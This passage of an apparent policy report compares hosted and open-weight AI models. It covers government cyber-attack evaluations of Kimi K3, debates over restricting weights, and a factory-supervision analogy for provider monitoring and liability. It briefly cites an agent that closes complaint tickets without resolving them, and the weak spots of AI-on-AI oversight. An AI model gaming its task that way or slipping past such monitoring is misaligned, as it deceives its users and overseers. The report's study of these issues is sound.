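AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network, although AISI regards those results as weaker evidence because it has few such tests. The 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, so outsiders can't easily check how much the gap narrowed.

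A more serious problem is that this way of measuring the gap shows how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, which may differ from how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. Suppose closed models score 50 in February and jump to 80 in April. An open model that scores 50 in June looks four months behind. If no open model reaches 80 until the following February, defenders had ten months to prepare.

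In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

Price may matter as much as ability. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. An attacker who uses a weaker model against dozens of targets may do more harm than one who uses a better model against a single target.

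### Kimi K3 under test

British and American officials tested K3 together while it was only a hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. One of the two tests was The Last Ones. The other used 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards turning a flaw into a working attack.

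| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score on browser flaws** | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| **Flaws that gave full control, out of 41** | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Average steps on the network, out of 32** | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if told to and given access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

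The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) says the results fit AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The comparison is loose because the joint assessment doesn't convert K3's scores into months. The assessment also calls its results preliminary and bases its overall rating of K3 on the browser test alone.

The scores probably exaggerate the advantage an ordinary attacker would get from a hosted American model. The officials switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do, and a paying customer can't switch them off. K3 attempted the attacks with its normal safeguards in place. A hosted model that refuses to help may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker model that complies.

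The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is much better at general work than at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced attacks, so those answers would have taught K3 little about them. If this is right, Anthropic's safeguards limited the abilities of a model it doesn't control. But Fable had been on general sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3, which left little time for copying. K3 may instead have had less training on hacking.

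The best models have improved since July. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". We cannot tell from AISI's estimate of four to seven months how soon an open model will be able to do the same.

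### The July letter and Amodei's reply

K3's release worried the American government, which considered measures against Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies led by Microsoft published a letter against restrictions. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI.

The letter argues that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Closed models can leak, people can misuse them, and they can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If a few companies run all the advanced models, one failure affects a great many people. With open weights, researchers everywhere can study a model, find its faults and develop safeguards.

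The signatories had commercial reasons to say this, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Amazon rents out computers. But recent events support what they said. The withdrawal of Fable showed how much can depend on one provider, and outsiders could not have seen the eleven-month gap in an Anthropic classifier. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

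Outside scrutiny is better at finding faults than at fixing them in copies people already have. When Drupal's security team repairs a flaw, it tells website owners to upgrade, and most want to because the flaw puts their sites at risk. If a researcher finds that K3 gives dangerous help too readily, Moonshot can publish a safer version, but the people who want that help will keep the old one.

Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He also said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed restricting chip sales to China, acting against large-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

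Amodei argues for common tests because he thinks nobody should decide in advance whether open models are more dangerous. The letter claims that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, particularly in biology. An attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He would settle such questions by testing each model before release.

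Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells only hosted models and would benefit from limits on open ones. But that interest doesn't make the argument for testing wrong, and a rule that covers closed models would apply to Anthropic too.

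Even so, a common test would not treat the two kinds of model equally. Suppose a hosted model and an open one are equally able to help with a cyber attack. The hosted model's provider can add a classifier, show that it works and pass, but the open model's developer cannot promise that users will keep the classifier running. If the test counts safeguards that users can remove, open models will pass too easily. A test that ignores those safeguards may keep an open model off the market while allowing an equally capable hosted one. This difference may be justified, but a government cannot decide from testing alone how much extra risk to accept in return for openness.

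### Holding weights back

Those who favour limits on release start from the fact that a developer can still publish weights it has kept private for six months, but cannot recall published weights if it then discovers a serious danger. When we don't know how dangerous a model is, it makes sense to wait, provided that waiting teaches us something or gives defenders time to prepare.

Models can also become more capable after release. Casper and colleagues note that further training or more time to reason can take a model well beyond the abilities its developer advertised. A test at release could therefore underestimate what people will do with the same weights a year later. The provider of a hosted model can test it again and add restrictions.

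Buytaert accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restrictions. He would still allow a government to block a release only if it were clear that the model made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

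His second condition is hard to meet when several countries publish models. If Moonshot had kept K3 private, attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which completed 11 steps of the simulated network, compared with K3's 17. A ban on releasing K3 would have denied them only those six extra steps. Limiting release does the most good when it applies to the best open model and no similar model is about to appear elsewhere.

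Some AI safety experts expect the United States to ban the publication of open-weight models. Hedlin makes a related objection to such a ban. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so a ban would leave the rest of the world using those. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that produce American open-weight models meeting set standards for performance and safety. The United States could then share its methods for making such models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

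### Sixteen unsolved problems

Hedlin's plan depends on methods that researchers have not yet developed. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, from choosing the training data to tracking a model after release.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more promising ideas, because it is difficult to remove knowledge a model has already learned. In one experiment, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It may not suit hacking at all, because defending a system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

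A model may be able to look up what it never learned. Researchers found that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answers. This seriously limits filtering, because many models can now search the web.

Developers also rarely test what other people could turn their models into, so their tests can miss the main risk of publishing a model. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately trying to make it harmful and then testing the result before release.

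A developer could in principle release a model in stages by publishing part of it and keeping the rest on its own computers, tying it to particular hardware, or encrypting it. None of these techniques is ready for a model like K3. Encryption methods that let a model run without revealing its weights are practical for tens of millions of parameters, and K3 has tens of thousands of times as many. Moonshot staged K3's release more simply, by hosting the model for eleven days before publishing it. That gave government testers time for a preliminary look, but hardly enough for anyone to act on what they found.

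Other methods could help investigators identify a model and trace its origin. For instance, investigators might show that a criminal's model was an altered copy of K3. This would help them understand how open models spread, but they would first have to obtain the criminal's copy.

### Beijing's two aims

The Chinese government could stop companies like Moonshot from publishing weights, so its policy matters more for the leading open models than US policy does. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". He also called for stronger awareness of risk and said that AI must remain secure and controllable, so Webster disagrees with observers who took the speech as full support for open weights. He thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

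Beijing has good reasons to allow publication for now. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit Chinese companies that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on computers those companies don't have to provide.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, since the government watches the Chinese internet closely and few people could afford to run the best models privately. He thinks Beijing is more likely to tighten the rules if open models start to threaten Chinese computer systems. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that Beijing was apparently already considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Such restrictions could keep K3's successors off Hugging Face, but people outside China would still have K3.

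## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A company that hosts an AI model is like a mill owner, because it keeps the expensive machine and can watch people use it. Someone who downloads a model's weights is like a weaver with a loom at home. How closely the comparison holds depends on whether the company is supervising its customers or the model.

### Who is the worker?

| In the mill | Supervising the user | Supervising the model |
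|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | The provider | The customer who sets the task, or the provider |
| **Worker** | The customer | The model |
| **Tool** | The model | Software, passwords and databases |
| **Material** | The customer's questions and files | Files and web pages that the model reads |
| **Product** | Whatever the customer makes with the answers | The finished task |
| **Overseer** | Classifiers and staff who review logs | People or programs that review the model's actions |
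| **Inspector** | Officials or evaluators who check how the provider monitors use | Officials or evaluators who test the model |

When a hosted AI provider supervises its users, it still differs from a factory in who pays whom. A mill owner paid the weaver, but the customer brings her own material and pays the provider. She is more like a framework knitter renting a frame in a workshop, except that the provider also supervises her work.

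When the model is the worker, the customer becomes an employer. OpenAI told users of an agent, a model that can carry out tasks in a web browser, "you're always in control". Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that this makes the user responsible. A programmer who gives Claude a long task can be an employer, because she has to watch Claude, and also a worker, because Anthropic watches her.

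Other writers have compared AI with factory supervision or treated the model as a worker. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) warn that employers could use digital technology to control their staff minute by minute, a modern version of the discipline Thompson described. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, traces AI to the measurement of labour. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) analyses multi-agent systems using the economics of delegating work to someone whose aims or knowledge differ from one's own. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) suggests that old principles of managing people may also suit teams that include AI agents.

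None of these works compares the customer to the worker, hosting to the factory, or open weights to the cottage. That part of the comparison is original to this report, so these works can't be cited to support it.

### Watching the work or judging the result

Hosting lets the provider supervise the process, but it centralises only the machine, not the people using it. It therefore belongs in the cell of Langlois's grid that combines process supervision with dispersed workers, which was empty until employers could track lorries and log calls. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that a provider can see how customers open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their queries follow, long before a regulator could. He thinks providers may be the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost. However, providers can't see how customers use an answer after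 receiving it.

Open weights are a poor match for the putting-out system because the developer has less control than the merchant had. The merchant could not watch a spinner work, but her yarn came back to him and he could find out who had spun it. Nothing comes back to Moonshot from people who run K3 on their own machines, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers in this position cannot trace a particular misuse to its source. The provider of a hosted model can add a hidden mark to the model's output, but users who have the weights can remove such marks. Moonshot therefore can neither supervise how these people use K3 nor monitor what it produces for them.

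The main reason for factory discipline was that workers, like Clark's weavers, would rather have worked less. That reason disappears when the model is the worker. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that developers could design agents that do not shirk, so nobody would need to monitor their effort. But they compare training an agent with writing a contract, which can never cover everything the employer wants, so an agent that does not shirk may still work on the wrong thing.

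*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' complaints without resolving them. A weaver on piece rates who let faults pass did much the same. Geraghty's argument that overseers protected quality as well as quantity therefore applies to agents better than Clark's does.

If an agent takes 600 actions a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, the checking takes ten hours. *How to Count AIs* (2026) warns that such surveillance costs could outweigh the value of using an agent. The employer can save time by reviewing fewer actions, but then more mistakes get through.

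Judging only the finished product works for short tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because people could check them in seconds. Longer tasks take more expertise to check, and using AI to check them can create false confidence if both systems share the same blind spots. It is reasonable to worry about this when Anthropic uses Claude to search for break-ins by Claude models.

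### What an inspector can find

Hosted models, like mills, are easy for inspectors to find. METR can send people to Anthropic, but there is no office it can visit to learn what thousands of people are doing with an open-weight model like K3.

A mill was easier to inspect than a data centre because an inspector could walk in and see children at the machines. A visitor to a data centre sees only computers, so an outside evaluator depends on records that the provider keeps and chooses to share, much as the superintendents of the 1830s depended on a mill's registers.

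Open weights make another kind of inspection easier. Anyone with enough computing power can test K3 without asking Moonshot, and can repeat someone else's test to check whether it was honest. Catalini and colleagues argue that this lets people verify a model instead of trusting its developer. They say that only evidence can settle whether this benefit outweighs the extra misuse, but they expect it does, because most people who use open models mean no harm. That reason seems insufficient, because one attacker could do more damage than thousands of well-meaning users could prevent.

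An inspector could check a mill's machines and how people used them in one visit, because both were in the same building. Hosting an AI model makes it easier to inspect how people use it, but the model itself is easier to inspect when its weights are published.

### Expensive machines

Langlois argued that large markets justified costly equipment, which made supervision worthwhile. AI also has high fixed costs. Suppose a set of chips costs $50 an hour whether or not anyone is using it. A firm that needs only 5% of the capacity pays the full $50 if it owns the chips, but could pay as little as $2.50 to a data centre that rents the rest to other customers.

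This is a good reason to run large models centrally, but not a reason for the developer to run them. Seven companies were selling access to K3 on the day Moonshot published it. In Coventry, too, weavers shared a costly engine without an overseer.

Clark's argument about idle capital does not apply to hosted AI either. A weaver who missed work left her loom idle, so the owner had a reason to make her work. If one customer sends fewer requests, the provider can sell the computing time to another, so it has no need to make anyone use the model more.

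A stronger reason for hosting is that it lets the developer charge for access. Training a model is expensive, and once the weights are public, other companies can sell access to it without paying to train it. The closest parallel in the cotton trade may be Arkwright's licence terms, if Hills is right that Arkwright used them to stop cottagers copying his water frame. If providers host mainly to be paid, their ability to supervise customers is largely a by-product, and they may not use it as much as the public would like.

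### Copies, customers and shared faults

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas a second loom cost about as much to build as the first. The spinning jenny spread quickly because people could copy its design, but each of them still had to build a machine. Someone who copies weights gets a finished model, although they still need computers to run it.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because others can copy them. J. & J. Cash could turn its cottage workshops into one factory, but nobody can turn an open-weight model back into a hosted one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes letting developers release more capable models only as they demonstrate that doing so is safe. Stout uses the same fact to argue against export controls on weights, because he thinks such controls work better on bulky equipment. The two positions are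 compatible, since easy copying is a reason both to be careful before release and to expect little from controls afterwards.

A provider that bans a customer loses revenue, whereas a mill that dismissed an unreliable weaver lost a worker it could often replace. In this respect, providers are more like the Yorkshire manufacturers who accepted short hanks to keep their spinners. Those manufacturers needed the Worsted Act to free them from the pressure to be lenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure on AI developers, who risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a model for more testing.

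One provider's mistake can also reach far more people than one mill owner's could. Suppose each of 100 mills independently has a 1% chance of a serious supervision failure in a given year. On average one mill fails, and there is almost no chance that all of them do. If a single provider with the same 1% chance serves everyone, the average harm is unchanged, but it all comes at once. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap was a fault of this kind, and the withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 showed that a government order to one company can have the same reach.

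Open weights only partly avoid this problem. Thousands of people may run copies with the same flaw, and a popular altered version can spread weakened safeguards to all its users. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents will make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes will not cancel out. They mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The provider of a hosted model can at least correct it for every user at once.

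### When other people get the benefit

A mill owner hired an overseer because he expected to profit. Even if he had to share the gain through higher wages, he kept enough that nobody needed to force him to supervise. By contrast, when an AI provider stops a criminal from using its model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients.

Suppose a monitoring system costs the provider 3, prevents harm of 10 to other people and earns the provider 1 by improving its reputation. Society gains 10 + 1 − 3 = 8, but the provider loses 2. If the law makes the provider pay for some of the harm its customers cause, monitoring also reduces those payments.

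| Share of the harm the provider pays for | Provider's gain from monitoring |
|---|---|
| **0%** | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
| **10%** | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 |
| **20%** | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 |
| **50%** | 1 + 5 − 3 = 3 |

Monitoring pays for itself only if the provider bears at least 20% of the harm. More generally, the provider's share must be at least (c − b) / h, where c is the cost of monitoring, b is what it earns the provider and h is the harm it prevents.

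The best historical parallel here is the fencing of dangerous machinery rather than the overseer. Mill owners paid for the fences, while much of the benefit went to workers who avoided injury, and Parliament had to make the owners install the fences.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a provider may invest too little even in preventing accidents that hurt its own business customers, because it cannot charge them for the full benefit. His model leaves out catastrophic risks. The problem should be worse for strangers, who have no contract with the provider and pay it nothing.

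### Making the provider pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a similar problem for online platforms. A platform charges businesses for access to its users and can spend money to find and block the harmful ones, but it loses the fee from each one it blocks. If the fee is 2 and the platform expects to pay only 1 in damages, it makes more money by letting the business stay. Without liability, the platform does too little to find harmful businesses. The analysis is the same if the victims are bystanders.

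They find platform liability unnecessary if wrongdoers can pay for all the harm and courts make them do so. We can reasonably hope for this with a careless company but not with an anonymous hacker in another country, so the case for making AI providers liable is strongest for deliberate attacks.

But full liability may make a provider too cautious. Suppose the provider in the example could also install a stricter classifier, which costs another 3 and prevents another 4 of harm but wrongly refuses innocent requests worth 2 to the customers who sent them. Society would lose 1. A provider that pays for all the harm but does not bear its customers' loss would gain 1, so it would install the classifier. If it bears between 20% and 75% of the harm, it pays for the useful monitoring but not the stricter classifier. Hua and Spier likewise find that the best level of liability may be less than the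 full harm, because a platform that faces very large damages may check too much.

A government could instead require monitoring directly. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one also cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Someone must also be able to check whether the company is following the rule. Liability requires less inspection beforehand, but it works only if victims can show which model the attacker used.

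Two proposals would divide the risk differently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours holding developers liable, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents even if they were not careless. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they joined a private oversight scheme. In the example above, the provider would then bear none of the harm, so the scheme itself would have to require monitoring.

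Neither approach can make Moonshot monitor copies of K3 that it cannot see. If a developer is liable for what people do with published weights, its main choices are to make the model safer before release or not to publish it. If only hosted providers are liable, their prices may rise and push some users towards open models that nobody monitors. A rule that looks neutral can favour the kind of business that can comply more cheaply, as in Marvel's account of steam and water mills.

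### What users get for being watched

Langlois calls the extra pay that Clark found in the mills a "disgust premium", because it compensated workers for something they disliked. Customers of hosted models may get a better model instead of a wage. In return, they put up with mistaken refusals, accept that their access could end without warning and let the provider keep their data.

If price and convenience are equal, a user will accept supervision only as long as the hosted model's advantage is worth more to her than avoiding supervision. The next table uses invented monthly values for three users who all value the hosted model's extra ability equally.

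| User | Burden of supervision | Choice if the hosted model is worth 20 more | Choice if it is worth 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmer** | 3 | Hosted | Hosted |
| **Hospital** | 12 | Hosted | Open |
| **Attacker** | 60 | Open | Open |

As the hosted model's advantage over open-weight models shrinks, more users leave and the provider can see less of what people do with AI. Attackers, whom the monitoring is meant to catch, have the most reason to leave first, because it might stop their attacks altogether. Honest users stay, and the provider continues to log their requests.

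Hosting still provides some protection after an attacker leaves the hosted service, because he has to use a weaker open model. But that protection also shrinks as open models catch up. AISI estimates that they trail hosted models by four to seven months in hacking ability, which suggests that the protection is already limited, although a gap in months doesn't measure how much more an attacker could do with the stronger model.

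Stout says that if customers abandon the leading hosted models, this shows that those models' advantage isn't worth the price. That is true for the customers, but they choose without considering the people whom monitoring would have protected. A free choice between hosted and open models can therefore still leave too little oversight.

Handloom weavers offer some evidence that people will give up a lot to avoid supervision. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, they earned about twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but over 25% less by 1820, when there were still about 240,000 of them. The historian Eric Hobsbawm concluded that tens of thousands accepted starvation wages rather than enter the factory. But cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, mostly women and children, so many handloom weavers probably had no factory job to refuse.

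### Convenience and price

The obvious objection is that most people choose a hosted model because it works in a browser and they never have to think about chips, not because it is the most capable. If so, a provider could keep its customers, and keep seeing what they do, even if open models were just as capable.

This is probably right about most ordinary users. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that AI products are now systems that search and act, and that the weights supply only part of their ability. A company with better tools around its model could stay ahead of an open model with equally good weights. But other companies can build convenient products around open models too. The developer of the open model can't supervise the people who use those products, though the host may still be able to. Convenience also does little to keep attackers on hosted models, because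 they will put up with a lot of trouble to avoid being caught.

Price could favour either system. Hosted models are cheaper for small users because those users share chips. But Nagle and Yue, in research reported by MIT Sloan, argue that open models can push the price of use down towards the cost of computing, while a market with few sellers of closed models leads to high markups. If hosted models cost more, their greater ability has to make up for both the higher price and the burden of supervision.

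Providers can also make supervision easier to accept. They could delete records sooner, refuse fewer innocent requests or promise customers a way to appeal, much as a mill owner could have shortened the day instead of raising wages. Some of these changes would weaken the monitoring, but a more accurate classifier would help both customers and the public.

A deeper objection is that mills and AI companies supervise people for such different reasons that we can learn little about one from evidence about the other. The objection is correct for numbers, because Clark's extra third of output measures cloth, and nobody can convert it into break-ins prevented. The burden of supervision also differs. A mill worker gave up control of 60 to 70 hours a week, while a programmer who dislikes Anthropic's data rules can use something else.
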